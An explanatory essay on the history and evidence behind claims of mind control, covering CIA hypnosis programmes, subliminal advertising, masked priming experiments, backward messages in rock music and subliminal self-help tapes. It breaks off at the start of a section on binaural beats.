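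Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff of Cornell University studied Soviet and Chinese interrogation for the CIA and published a version of their report in 1956. They found that interrogators used old police methods such as isolation, lack of sleep, cold, hunger and forced standing. An exhausted prisoner with nobody else to talk to could become attached to his interrogator and start to accept that he was guilty. Hinkle and Wolff found no sign that the interrogators used hypnosis or secret drugs, or that psychologists had designed their methods.

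The prisoners' behaviour shows that captors who control a person's food, sleep and company can extract false confessions and sometimes sincere-sounding beliefs. The effect of the words depended on this coercion, and the beliefs mostly faded after the men were released. These studies relied on interviews, and men who faced suspicion at home had good reason to play down any lasting sympathy for their captors. Even so, the American authorities, who questioned the men closely, would probably have noticed large numbers of hidden converts.

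By then the idea had appeared in fiction. In Richard Condon's novel *The Manchurian Candidate* (1959), communist scientists turn a captured American soldier into an assassin who obeys orders when he sees the queen of diamonds and remembers nothing afterward. Biderman and Zimmer's *The Manipulation of Human Behavior* (1961), a collection of scientific reviews on interrogating unwilling people, said that alarm and speculation had overshadowed sober work on which dangers were real. Orne wrote its chapter on hypnosis.

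### ARTICHOKE and MKULTRA

From 1951 the CIA ran a programme called ARTICHOKE to find ways to control people with drugs, hypnosis and other methods. In January 1954 the programme's staff considered whether they could make a man attempt an assassination involuntarily. They concluded that they probably could not in this case, because they would meet him only at a social gathering and would have little or no control over him. No surviving record shows that anyone carried out the plan.

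The next month Morse Allen, who ran ARTICHOKE's hypnosis work, tried a staged version on two secretaries. John Marks describes the test in *The Search for the "Manchurian Candidate"* (1979), which draws on CIA records he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Allen hypnotized both women, told one to stay asleep, and told the other that if she could not wake her friend, she would be angry enough to kill. He left an unloaded pistol nearby. The second secretary had said earlier that she was afraid of guns, but she picked it up and pulled the trigger. Afterwards she seemed to remember nothing and denied that she would ever shoot anyone.

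The secretary could have reasoned, as the Sydney students did six years later, that the people in charge would not let her kill a colleague. Allen had no comparison group of people pretending to be hypnotized. Marks reports that Allen himself thought he had shown little more than a young volunteer's willingness to obey someone she trusted, and doubted that hypnosis would work as well in a real operation.

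Others hoped to use hypnosis to hide messages. *The Military Application of Hypnotism* (1954), a memo in the CIA's files, proposed giving a secret to a deeply hypnotized soldier and sending him to Berlin on a routine assignment. He would not remember the message or know that he had been hypnotized, and only a designated colonel would be able to hypnotize him again and recover it. *Studies in the Military Application of Hypnotism*, a related proposal also in the CIA's files, made the optimistic estimate that one in five people could be hypnotized deeply enough, which still ruled out most people.

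George Estabrooks, a psychologist at Colgate University and a leading believer in hypnotic coercion, later claimed in *Hypnosis Comes of Age* (1971) that he had helped prepare many such couriers during the Second World War, and told of one success with an army captain. But *I don’t think Louis Jolyon West wrote the research proposal* (2023), a blog post about the CIA proposals, points out that in the 1957 edition of his book on hypnotism he had described the courier only as a possible use. Secrecy could explain why he waited, but it does not explain his claim to have formulated guidelines for American techniques in both world wars, since he was in his early twenties when the first one ended.

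A spy also has to hypnotize people who don't want to cooperate. *Hypnosis in Interrogation*, a review on the CIA's website, examined old claims that a hypnotist could do this by whispering to people while they slept. It found no case records behind the claims and concluded that textbook writers had been copying them from each other.

In 1953 the CIA began a larger programme, MKULTRA, which is best known for giving LSD to people without their knowledge. In 1973 Richard Helms, the agency's departing director, ordered the programme's files destroyed. Staff later found boxes of mostly financial records that had survived because they were stored elsewhere. In August 1977 the new director, Stansfield Turner, testified about them at a Senate hearing and listed 149 subprojects, eight of which dealt with hypnosis.

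Those records show who received money and for what general purpose, but often not what the researchers did or found. Nobody can establish how many people the programme harmed, or rule out an experiment that left no trace. But the missing files are not evidence of a hidden success. The surviving ARTICHOKE papers describe attempts and hopes, but no case in which hypnosis turned an agent into an assassin.

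Orne received money through MKULTRA, and he and Evans thanked the Human Ecology Fund, which Wolff had helped to set up and which the CIA used to pay researchers secretly. Their argument depends on what the fakers did, and they published their procedure in enough detail for any laboratory to check this. They also reported that hypnotized people would throw acid, which would not have helped the CIA if it wanted the public to think that hypnosis was harmless.

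### What hypnosis does do

Many suggestible people go on responding to hypnotic suggestions when they think they are alone, which suggests that hypnosis is not only acting. In *Post-hypnotic suggestion, amnesia, and hypnotisability*, Barnier and McConkey (1998) analysed the responses of 4,753 Australian students to a standard set of suggestions. They found that the posthypnotic suggestion, the kind a programmed agent would depend on, was among the more difficult ones.

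Pain relief is one of the best-supported effects of hypnosis. In *The effectiveness of hypnosis for pain relief* (2019), Trevor Thompson and colleagues combined the results of 85 experiments in which researchers caused pain in volunteers, for example with heat or cold. When the hypnotist directly suggested that the pain would lessen, highly suggestible people reported about 42 percent less pain, and people of medium suggestibility about 29 percent less. People of low suggestibility benefited little. Volunteers know when someone is hypnotizing them, so these trials cannot fully separate the effect of the suggestion from the effect of expecting it to work. Many researchers think that expectation is part of how hypnosis works. The effect is large enough to be useful to patients, but because it occurs in people who want relief, it is a poor guide to what they would do against their will.

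Researchers still disagree about why the responses feel involuntary. Some, such as Nicholas Spanos, have argued that people act on purpose to meet the demands of the situation and interpret their actions as involuntary. Others think that hypnosis partly separates control of an action from awareness of it. According to a more recent theory, called cold control, the person intends the act but is not aware of intending it. Sanger and Pietras (2026) use the term phenomenological control for people's ability to change their own experience to suit a goal. On this view, subjects produce the experience themselves, following the hypnotist's suggestion.

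The sleeper-agent story also requires the response to survive outside the laboratory. In one experiment, Orne and his colleagues told hypnotized people to touch their foreheads whenever they heard the word "experiment". A receptionist then tested them by using the word as they left the building and again when they arrived the next day. Five of 17 hypnotized people responded both times, and none of the fakers did. For those five, the response was more than a show for the hypnotist. But it was a harmless gesture, it lasted a day, and the other 12 people did not respond consistently.

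In *Posthypnotic Responding Away from the Hypnotic Setting* (1998), Amanda Barnier and Kevin McConkey gave highly hypnotizable people a posthypnotic suggestion to mail the experimenter a postcard every day. In Cosmic Pancakes' *Amanda Barnier Interview*, Barnier recalls handing out stacks of 150 cards. She calls the feeling that an action is just happening a "break in authorship".

In a second experiment, Barnier and McConkey gave the suggestion to hypnotized people and to fakers, and the hypnotized people sent more cards. Both experiments also included people whom the researchers had simply asked to send a card every day. These people sent as many cards as the hypnotized group in the second experiment and more in the first, so the experiments don't show that hypnosis influenced people more strongly than a simple request did.

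## Subliminal advertising since 1957

James Vicary, a market researcher, announced his results at a press conference on 12 September 1957. According to the Advertising Age report quoted in *Advertising, Subliminal*, he said he had run the test for six weeks at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, and that some 45,000 people had attended in that time. His equipment laid two messages over the film for up to 1/3,000 of a second, one telling people to eat popcorn and the other to drink Coca-Cola. *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?* (Ornes, 2008) says the messages appeared every five seconds during the film *Picnic*. Vicary claimed that Coca-Cola sales had risen by 18.1 percent and popcorn sales by nearly 58 percent.

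According to *The Subliminal*, Vicary had already attracted some attention by measuring how often women blinked while they shopped, which he hoped would show their interest in the goods. According to B&T, an advertising magazine, he thought Americans would prefer invisible advertisements to annoying ones, but one American magazine responded by welcoming its readers to 1984, a reference to George Orwell's novel about a totalitarian state.

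William Dawson, a congressman from Utah, complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting. Time reported that the FCC's chairman promised to investigate whether anyone was already using subliminal advertising on television, and that all three networks hastily denied it. In January 1958 Vicary flashed "Eat Popcorn" at an audience of congressmen, officials and reporters, who saw nothing, as he had told them to expect. First Things' *Eat Popcorn* records that Senator Charles Potter said afterwards, "I think I want a hot dog."

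A demonstration like this could not reassure anyone who was worried, because seeing nothing odd on the screen does not rule out a hidden message. According to an article from Fairleigh Dickinson University, people cannot experience a subliminal message, so they cannot know they are receiving one. Only the person who hid it knows, so anyone who believes in such messages has to imagine somebody hiding them.

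The CIA, which had already been experimenting with hypnosis for years, also took an interest. A 1958 paper in its files suggested that some people could sometimes be influenced to act abnormally without being aware of it, a much weaker claim than that subliminal advertising could sell popcorn to a whole cinema audience.

### Two failed tests and a confession

The president of the Psychological Corporation, a testing company, challenged Vicary to repeat his experiment, according to Live Science's *Does subliminal messaging really work?* When an independent research company ran a controlled test of the machine, sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola did not rise.

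The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation held a more public trial in January 1958, with Vicary's agreement. During a popular Sunday-night programme it flashed a message telling viewers to telephone. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* reports 352 flashes in half an hour, about one every five seconds, and no noticeable rise in telephone use during or after the programme.

The broadcaster had announced the test beforehand and asked viewers to guess the message. According to Pratkanis, roughly 500 people wrote in and none guessed correctly, but almost half said the programme had made them hungry or thirsty. They had presumably heard about Vicary's popcorn claims, so this looks like an expectancy effect. A believer could object that viewers had no reason to make a phone call, whereas people in a cinema often want a drink. Psychologists took that objection seriously forty years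 later, but it didn't help Vicary's case, because his attempt with popcorn had also failed.

*How a Publicity Blitz Created The Myth of Subliminal Advertising* (Rogers, 1992) recounts that Vicary had avoided giving details of his experiment by citing a patent application. He then gave an interview to Advertising Age in 1962, and accounts differ on how much he admitted. Live Science reports that he confessed to fabricating the results. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* quotes him calling the experiment "a gimmick". According to Ornes, he said only that he had too little data to be meaningful. B&T reports that he said he had not done enough research to go public and regretted the whole thing. *Subliminal priming and persuasion* (Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, 2002) states that he never flashed anything on the screen.

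Accounts of what the cinema's manager said conflict too. B&T reports that he told a film trade paper the experiment had made no difference, which implies that it took place. Rogers found that the manager denied any such test had happened. The words that writers quote from the 1962 interview fit either version, since someone could use the word "gimmick" whether he had a little bad data or none. Nobody has ever produced the sales figures, so there is no result to explain either way.

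### Hidden pictures and broadcasting bans

In the 1970s Wilson Bryan Key, a media writer based in Canada, revived the scare with *Subliminal Seduction* and further books. He argued that advertisers hid sexual words and figures in their pictures. In one of his best-known examples, a drinks advertisement, he found figures in the ice cubes. Key's claim differed from Vicary's because magazine readers could look at the pictures for as long as they liked.

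Key's claim that artists hid figures in advertisements was also much harder to test. If a reader could not find the figure, Key could say that the artist had hidden it well. The science writer Martin Gardner complained that Key cited studies without identifying who had done them or where, and pointed out that people easily see familiar shapes in chaotic ones. Cecil Adams, who wrote The Straight Dope, said that Key had objected to the sexual imagery on the cover of one of Key's own books, an unaltered photograph of a martini glass. Even if an artist had drawn a figure in the ice in a drink advertisement, Key would still have needed to show that the figure increased sales.

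The American networks and the National Association of Broadcasters banned subliminal advertising in June 1958. In 1974, after complaints that some stations had broadcast a subliminal advertisement, the FCC declared the technique contrary to the public interest. Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues report in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain* (2009) that Britain and Australia had made it illegal and that the United States had not, although the FCC could revoke a broadcaster's licence for using it. An Australian newspaper nevertheless reported a 2007 case involving 40-millisecond flashes of brand logos. The European Union's AI Act now prohibits some AI systems that use subliminal techniques.

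These bans are poor evidence that the technique works. The American broadcasters adopted theirs after nine months of public anger and a Canadian test that had found no effect.

### What a masked image does

Psychologists had been studying unseen images since the nineteenth century, and their research did not depend on Vicary. The usual method is masked priming. Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013), in *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, used it with well-known logos such as those of McDonald's and Nike. They told participants to expect some flashes but did not mention logos. One trial went like this:

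1. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen for 480 milliseconds, so that the participant looked there.
2. Patterns of random dots covered the same spot for 67 milliseconds.
3. The prime, for example the McDonald's logo, replaced the dots for 17 milliseconds.
4. After a blank of 50 milliseconds, more random dots appeared for 67 milliseconds. These were the mask.
5. Following another blank, of 200 milliseconds, a string of capital letters appeared. This was the target.
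6. The participant pressed one key if the letters made a word and another if they did not, and the computer recorded the reaction time.

The mask of dots matters as much as the short exposure. The visual system keeps processing an image after it leaves the screen, so the image can still be quite easy to see unless the dots interrupt that processing.

The 24 people who saw the sequence above typically answered in 492 milliseconds when the target was the brand in the logo, and in 547 milliseconds when it was another brand. The logo therefore sped up their answers by 55 milliseconds, or about a tenth. It sped up answers to an associated word, such as HAMBURGER after the McDonald's logo, by 21 milliseconds. Participants also made fewer mistakes when the brand matched.

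These effects are real and suggest that the brain can extract some meaning from an image that a person barely sees or does not see. The logo helped people reach the right answer a little sooner, but that answer was the same whichever logo came first, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the logo made anyone want a hamburger.

The effect also tends to vanish quickly. Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues reported in 1996 that the influence of masked words was very short-lived. Muscarella and colleagues describe the usual view that it fades within a few hundred milliseconds, and their experiment looked for exceptions. When they put five seconds between the logo and the target, participants still recognized a matching brand name 26 milliseconds faster. The advantage for associated words shrank to 12 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers called this condition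 "minimally conscious" because participants may have picked up fragments of the logo, but they also reported lasting effects from logos that participants did not consciously perceive at all. Five seconds is a long time in this kind of research, but shoppers have to remember an advertisement for longer than that.

### How to check that nobody saw it

A short exposure does not guarantee that a message is subliminal. *Subliminal Priming* (Elgendi, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) notes that some people can detect faces shown for 33 milliseconds, and that in one experiment people grasped the meaning of images shown in rapid series for 13 milliseconds each. Visibility also depends on the mask, the screen brightness and the viewer. Experimenters therefore have to test whether participants could see the prime.

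Experimenters can test whether people saw a prime in two ways. In a subjective test, the experimenter asks people whether they saw anything, or what it was. In an objective test, the experimenter shows the prime again under the same conditions and makes people choose between possible answers, guessing if necessary. If they do no better than chance, the experimenter has some reason to believe they could not see the prime.

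The two tests often give different results, because people can guess correctly at exposures so short that they say they saw nothing. A participant may have had a glimpse but not trusted it, forgotten it by the end of the session, or not wanted to admit spotting the trick.

An experiment can appear to show subliminal influence when the whole effect came from people who saw the message. Suppose an experimenter flashes the name of a drink at 100 people. Twenty glimpse it, and ten of them choose the drink because of what they saw. The other 80 are unaffected, so the drink gains ten percentage points. If the experimenter only asks at the end whether anyone noticed a brand name, and the twenty say they are not sure, the gain will look like the effect of an unseen message.

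Muscarella and colleagues criticize the best-known experiments on brands for using two methods that can underestimate how much people saw. Those experiments asked people what they had noticed, or asked them to name the prime. Naming a word after a glimpse is much harder than picking it from two options.

Objective tests can be too weak as well. In a test with 50 trials and two possible answers on each, someone who sees nothing should get about 25 right. A score has to reach about 32 before an experimenter can be reasonably confident that it was more than luck. Someone who can pick the right answer 60 percent of the time will score below 32 about two times in three, and the experimenter will count them as unaware. Averaging over a whole group can also hide a few people who see better than the rest.

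### Thirsty people

By the 1990s most psychologists had dismissed subliminal advertising. Pratkanis and Elliot Aronson had reviewed more than 200 papers on subliminal processes and found no clear evidence that hidden messages influenced attitudes or behaviour. Charles Trappey reached a similar conclusion in 1996 after combining the results of experiments on consumer choice. In a 1999 article from the Center for Inquiry, Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski replied to Pratkanis that the idea might be less far-fetched than the sceptics supposed.

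Masked images seemed to affect people's tastes. In one series of experiments, people liked unfamiliar Chinese characters better after a masked smiling face than after a scowling one. Strahan and colleagues argued that earlier attempts at persuasion had failed because they ignored what people wanted at the time. A hidden word such as "thirst" might bring drinking to mind, and a thirsty person might then act on it, but someone who had just had a glass of water would have no reason to.

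Researchers asked 81 students to eat and drink nothing for three hours, then gave them biscuits. Half could drink as much water as they liked, and the rest got none. All the students then did a word-recognition task while a computer flashed masked words for 16 milliseconds, either "thirst" and "dry" or "pirate" and "won". Finally, each student tasted two very sweet drinks alone, drinking as much as they wanted. Among the thirsty students, those primed with "thirst" and "dry" drank more. Among those who had drunk water, the words made no difference. However, the difference between these two results fell short of statistical significance, so the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears that the words' effect depends on thirst.

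A second experiment, with 35 thirsty students, added advertisements for two invented sports drinks, one promising to quench thirst and the other to restore electrolytes. The students then chose nine discount coupons for the drinks. Of those primed with the thirst words, 76 percent took more coupons for the thirst-quenching drink than for the other, compared with 42 percent of the remaining students. The two groups happened to differ in thirst on arrival, so Strahan and colleagues adjusted for this.

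They repeated the experiment twice, with 69 and 57 students. Across all three versions, 70 percent of the students who got the thirst words preferred the thirst-quenching drink, compared with 50 percent of the rest. That difference is large by the standards of advertising, but with about 160 people, the true difference could easily be anywhere from 5 to 35 points.

The hidden words persuaded nobody on their own, since every student also read an advertisement in plain view. Nor did hiding the words give them any special power. In one of the repeat experiments some students saw them for 300 milliseconds, long enough to read, and 66 percent of those students preferred the thirst-quenching drink, compared with 64 percent of those who got the hidden version. The popular theory that a message works better because people cannot see it predicts a difference here. (Experiments on priming with visible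 words later ran into serious trouble of their own.)

Other researchers found that thirst mattered too. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) reported that subliminal smiles made thirsty people pour and drink more, and that subliminal frowns made them pour and drink less. In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) flashed a brand name, as Vicary claimed to have done.

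Karremans and colleagues showed participants the name of an iced tea, "Lipton Ice", 25 times during a visual task, for 23 milliseconds each time. A control group saw the meaningless letters "Npeic Tol". Participants then chose between Lipton Ice and a brand of mineral water. Thirstier participants were more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they had been shown its name. In a second experiment, with 105 people, the researchers made half of them thirsty with a salty sweet and found the same pattern.

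The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had to buy or drink anything. Bermeitinger and colleagues pointed out that the check on awareness was also fairly weak. Karremans and colleagues asked a separate group of people to report the hidden word, and they showed the word for 23 milliseconds, which is quite long for a subliminal prime. In the 1996 study by Greenwald and colleagues, some people could detect primes that lasted only 17 milliseconds.

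Bermeitinger and colleagues invented two logos for dextrose, a sugar that people in Germany take in tablet form to help them concentrate, and recruited 64 students to play a computer game. During the game, one of the logos flashed repeatedly for 10 milliseconds, masked, against a background of flickering flames. Between rounds, the students could help themselves to tablets from two bowls beside the screen, each labelled with one of the logos. The more tired a student was, the more they favoured the bowl with the flashed logo. Tiredness accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in that preference.

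Afterwards each student took a 50-trial objective test, and on average they could not tell which logo had appeared. Leaving out the few who scored above chance did not change the result. A test of that length can miss people who see a little, but it is still better evidence than asking students what they noticed. Another strength is that the students actually ate the tablets. But they rated their own tiredness and were not assigned to be tired or rested, so some other difference between them might explain the result.

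In *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, a study for a 2024 conference, Lynn Huestegge of the University of Würzburg returned to the subject of thirst and subliminal brand names. The first experiment, with 230 people, gave some hint that a hidden drink brand affected later choices. Huestegge then ran a second experiment with 146 people, making all of them as thirsty as possible because the effect should have been strongest in thirsty people, and found no effect.

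An experiment of that size has about a 70 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference in a simple choice between two drinks, so it could have missed one. But it was larger than any of the experiments by Strahan and colleagues, and the original studies were small and had surprising results, which publication bias favours. The effect on thirsty people may be real but smaller than it first looked, or it may not exist. A large experiment with a published plan, actual purchases and an objective test of awareness for every participant would do more to settle the question than another variation on the thirst experiments.

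### How close this comes to programming

If the positive results are right, subliminal messages can produce a specified result, at least on average, since the experimenters named the brand or behaviour in advance and got more of it. The effect does much worse on reliability. It depends on thirst or tiredness, and also seems to vary with personality. Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, flashed the words "Red Bull" and found a small average increase in preference for the drink. The increase was twice as large in people who like novelty and excitement, and absent in those who don't.

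Subliminal messages also bear on the test of independence from judgement, because a person cannot inspect a message they haven't seen. According to The Psychologist, Thijs Verwijmeren and his colleagues ran a study with 173 students in which they flashed the name of a soft drink to some of them for 17 milliseconds. They first warned half of that group that a subliminal message was coming and that such messages can affect behaviour. The warning kept the name from swaying those students' choice between two drinks, even though they could not see it. Even without a warning, participants in these studies were choosing between acceptable drinks when they were thirsty, or helping themselves to sugar when they were tired. None of these experiments got anyone to do something they objected to.

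The clearest weakness in the case for subliminal advertising is how briefly its effects last. In *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, Smarandescu and Shimp (2015) found that a hidden brand name influenced thirsty people in a simulated shop when they chose a drink straight away, but not when they chose 15 minutes later. Longer effects may be possible under special conditions. Muscarella and colleagues describe an experiment in which hidden words about studying affected students' effort on a difficult task for 25 minutes, but only when the experimenters had paired those words with positive words that the students could see.

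## Backward messages, self-help recordings and binaural beats since the 1970s

In the early 1980s, preachers in the United States and Canada warned parents that rock bands had recorded satanic messages backwards in their songs. They said teenagers who played the records normally would not notice the messages but would understand them unconsciously, and that this would lead them towards drugs, sex and crime. Gary Greenwald, a Californian pastor, lectured on these messages for two days in Lethbridge, Alberta, in the autumn of 1982 and finished with a rally where people smashed their records. Legislators in Arkansas soon passed a bill requiring warning stickers on albums with backward messages.

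Unlike Vicary's flashes, the sounds of a backward message are easy to perceive, but the listener cannot make out the words. For the message to work, the brain would have to reverse the speech and understand it without the listener noticing.

A radio announcer in Lethbridge asked two psychologists at the local university, John Vokey and Don Read, what such messages did to people. They could find no research on whether anyone understands reversed speech, so they ran their own experiments. In *Subliminal Messages* (1985), they pointed out that the pastor had confused the question of whether a message existed with the question of whether it affected listeners. He played songs backwards until his audience heard a message and took this as proof that the message was harming young people, although even a real message might have no effect on anyone.

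Some bands did hide messages, mostly as jokes after the scare had begun. Vokey's later chapter, also called *Subliminal Messages*, describes a muffled passage on Pink Floyd's album *The Wall* that, when played backwards, congratulates the listener on discovering "the secret message". Most of the other reported messages were coincidences. "Jesus loves you" sounds a little like "we smell sausage" in reverse.

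### What people can hear in reversed speech

Vokey and Read played reversed recordings to 65 psychology students and gave them some tasks that depended on the sound of the voice and others that depended on the meaning of the words.

| Task | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Is the speaker male or female? | 98.9% | 50% |
| Did the same man record both passages? | 78.5% | 50% |
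| Is the language English, French or German? | 46.7% | 33.3% |
| Did the sentence contain this word? | 55.8% | 50% |
| Is the sentence a question or a statement? | 52.1% | 50% |
| Do these two sentences mean the same? | 44.8% | 50% |
| Does the sentence make sense? | 45.2% | 50% |
| Is it from a nursery rhyme, Christian, satanic, pornographic or an advertisement? | 19.4% | 20% |

The students judged the speaker's sex and the type of sentence from the same recordings, one straight after the other. They were almost perfect at identifying the speaker's sex but close to guessing on the type of sentence, so bad tapes or bored students cannot explain the failure. They may have caught an occasional word, but they could not tell a Christian sentence from a satanic one.

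Two of the scores were significantly worse than guessing, which is odd, because a person needs some information to be reliably wrong. On the sentence pairs, the students probably went by sound and called matching pairs different, because Vokey and Read had put one sentence in the active voice and the other in the passive. The low scores for telling sense from nonsense are harder to explain, but someone who unconsciously understood the sentences should have scored above chance.

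The preachers worried mainly that backward messages would influence listeners without their noticing, and the two psychologists used a spelling test to check for this. A person who has just heard the sentence "A saxophone is a reed instrument" is more likely to write "reed" than "read" when someone dictates the word, even if they don't remember hearing the sentence. Vokey and Read played sentences like this backwards to the students and then gave them the spelling test. The sentences made no difference to how the students spelled the words.

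Nobody has shown that listeners can learn to decode reversed speech through practice. Perhaps they could with enough of it, and a fan may play an album hundreds of times, while these students heard the recordings in an experiment. But a fan who does not know what the message means has nothing to learn it from.

### How a listener comes to hear a message

Vokey and Read wanted to know why the pastor's audiences heard messages. They reversed readings of the 23rd Psalm and of "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, and listened until they could make out twelve phrases, including "I saw Satan" and "Saw a girl with a weasel in her mouth".

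The psychologists then asked the students to listen for each phrase. Half of the phrases came from the passage that was playing and half from the other one. The students agreed with the psychologists 84.6 percent of the time about which passage each phrase was in. A phrase therefore has to fit the sounds for people to hear it in reversed speech.

The phrases were probably not really there, though this result could suggest that they were. The students had already listened to "Jabberwocky" five times for other phrases when the psychologists asked them to listen for a new one that fitted it. About 83 percent heard it, but when asked, more than four in five of those said they had not heard it in any of the earlier playings. They needed someone to tell them what to listen for, as the pastor did before he played each song.

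The Arkansas bill was on the governor's desk when a local newspaper put the research on its front page. The bill went back to the state senate, which defeated it. Vokey and Read suspected that the senators, like many journalists, had misunderstood the experiments. One headline reported that professors had found no satanic messages in rock music, but they had never looked for any.

### The Judas Priest case

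On 23 December 1985, Raymond Belknap, 18, and Jay Vance, 20, spent the afternoon drinking beer, smoking marijuana and listening to *Stained Class*, an album by the British heavy metal band Judas Priest. They then went to a churchyard in Sparks, Nevada, and shot themselves. Belknap died immediately. Vance survived with severe injuries and died in 1988.

Their families sued the band and its record company, CBS, for damages. Vance had first told the police that "life sucks", and later blamed the lyrics of a song on the album. By the time the case came to trial in Reno in 1990, the families were blaming hidden messages instead. According to The Village Voice's *The Sad, Strange Tale of Judas Priest* (2020), they claimed that one song contained the words "Do it" seven times, too faint to hear consciously. Time's *Did The Music Say Do It?* reports that their lawyers also alleged satanic incantations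 audible when the music was played backwards.

The families had a legal reason to base their case on hidden messages rather than audible lyrics. In 1988 a California court had dismissed a similar suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne because the First Amendment to the American constitution protects free speech. *Do Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest Contribute to the Market Place* (Fitzer, 2016) notes that it also protected Judas Priest's audible lyrics. But the judge in Reno, Jerry Carr Whitehead, ruled before the trial that it did not cover subliminal messages. According to the University of Michigan's *Are subliminal messages legal?*, he reasoned that people cannot argue with or avoid a message they don't know they are receiving, so it adds nothing to public debate and invades their privacy. Suellen Fulstone, a lawyer for the defence, told Time that the subliminal argument was just a way around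 the First Amendment.

At the trial, the band's singer, Rob Halford, sang part of the disputed song on the witness stand. He also played the court accidental messages from the album, including "I, I, I asked her for a peppermint!" Howard Shevrin, a University of Michigan psychologist, testified for the families that a subliminal message could have contributed to the suicide. Vokey and Read helped the defence.

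Whitehead accepted that the "Do it" sounds were on the record, but he did not think the families had proved that the band put them there on purpose. In remarks quoted by Ultimate Classic Rock, he explained that people could make out the sounds only after someone had located, isolated and amplified them, and that an ordinary listener would not consciously notice them. These findings are easy to confuse with his findings about the sounds' effects.

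Whitehead dealt separately with causation, writing that the research he had seen did not prove that a hidden message could "precipitate conduct of this magnitude", even if the listener perceived it. The best evidence at the trial showed such messages causing nothing worse than anxiety, distress or tension. Vokey recalls the judgment differently, saying that the band won because the families could not prove intent, and he clearly wished that the judge had dismissed the whole idea as nonsense. The judgment supports him in part, since Whitehead said only that nobody had shown such an effect, not that it was impossible.

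The case against Judas Priest was a civil suit, so the court did not "acquit" the band, although some later accounts say it did. The families had to prove their case and failed. Their explanation had other problems too. "Do it" does not name an act, so the message could not have specified suicide, and many other people had listened to the album since 1978.

### Self-help recordings

Some parents feared hidden messages, but other people bought them on self-help tapes. The National Academies' *Subliminal Self-Help*, a chapter from a US National Research Council committee that reviewed ways to improve human performance, cites an estimate that Americans spent $50 million on subliminal tapes in 1987. A typical cassette cost $12.95 and played an hour of ocean surf and gulls. According to the brochure, the surf concealed hundreds of repetitions of sentences such as "I am a secure person". One company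 sold more than 100 programmes, including tapes to cure acne, improve bowling and restore hearing, and separate tapes for people who did and did not want a divorce.

Vokey reports that in 1979 about 50 department stores were playing hidden messages such as "I will not steal" under their background music. The stores said theft had fallen but offered no evidence.

A listener's ear may not be able to detect the hidden words on a self-help tape at all. Some companies played much louder surf or music over the words, whereas the mask in an experiment with pictures usually comes just after the picture. Other companies sped the words up until they became a high-pitched whine.

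In 1988, the psychologist Philip Merikle made about 40 voice prints from four companies' cassettes and found no sign of speech. Voice prints can miss very weak speech, so he also played people two cassettes that the manufacturer said were identical except that only one had hidden messages. The listeners could not reliably tell them apart, even after repeated tests. Studies had found subliminal effects only when people could detect the messages at least by guessing, so Merikle concluded that these tapes could not influence anyone's behaviour.

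He had tested only a handful of tapes, however, and many customers were convinced that theirs worked. One man reported finding a new job and tripling his salary shortly after receiving a tape called *Wealth and Prosperity*. A tape seller could reasonably say that customers care whether the tape works and have no interest in voice prints.

### Swapping the labels

In *Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), Anthony Greenwald, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues tested whether commercial tapes delivered the better memory or greater self-esteem they promised. They recruited 237 people who wanted such improvements. The volunteers took tests of both memory and self-esteem, listened to the tapes for about a month as the manufacturers recommended, and then were tested again.

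The researchers secretly put the wrong labels on half of the tapes, which produced four groups. Neither the volunteers nor the people testing them knew who had which tapes.

| What the tape contained | What the label said | What improves if the hidden words work | What improves if belief works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem messages | Self-esteem | Self-esteem | Self-esteem |
| Self-esteem messages | Memory | Self-esteem | Memory |
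| Memory messages | Self-esteem | Memory | Self-esteem |
| Memory messages | Memory | Memory | Memory |

If every label had been correct, a rise in a volunteer's self-esteem could have come from the hidden words or from expecting them to work. The researchers could separate these effects because half the volunteers with each recording had been given the wrong label. To measure the effect of the words, they could compare everyone who had the self-esteem recording with everyone who had the memory recording. Half of each group believed they had the other tape, so the effects of belief cancelled out. To measure the effect of belief, they could group the same people by label, because half of each of those groups had the other recording.

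*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* reports that the hidden words on neither kind of tape produced the effect its maker claimed. If about the same number of people used each recording, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. It could have missed a smaller benefit, but was unlikely to miss the life-changing one promised in the brochures.

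More than a third of the volunteers nevertheless thought they had improved in the area named on their tape's label. In the first of the three runs, about half did. Deseret News, which covered one run in 1990, reports that the tapes affected none of the 14 tests. Yet people with "self-esteem" tapes were almost three times as likely as people with "memory" tapes to say that their self-esteem had risen.

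On average, the volunteers' scores improved in both memory and self-esteem, whichever tape they had. Greenwald and colleagues called this a general placebo effect. It could also have come from practice, since everyone took the tests twice, or from people signing up when their self-esteem was unusually low and then recovering. A group with no tape would have helped show which explanation was right.

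Merikle and Skanes (1992), in *Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes*, studied overweight women who believed that subliminal tapes might help. Some got commercial weight-loss tapes, some placebo tapes and some no tape, and the researchers weighed them every week for five weeks. The commercial tapes did not help. The women without a tape lost about as much weight as the others, so the study found no sign of a placebo effect either.

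The National Research Council's committee concluded that there was "neither theoretical foundation nor experimental evidence" for claims that the tapes improve performance. It suggested two reasons why customers are satisfied anyway. Someone who buys a tape about making friends has already decided to make friends, and might do just as well by going to the beach every day for a month. People also don't like to admit that they wasted an hour a day listening to surf. The committee said that someone might be able to make a tape with detectable messages, but would still have to show that it worked.

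### Binaural beats

Sellers of binaural beats claim that a pair of tones can, without any hidden message, change the brain's rhythm and with it the listener's mood, attention or sleep.

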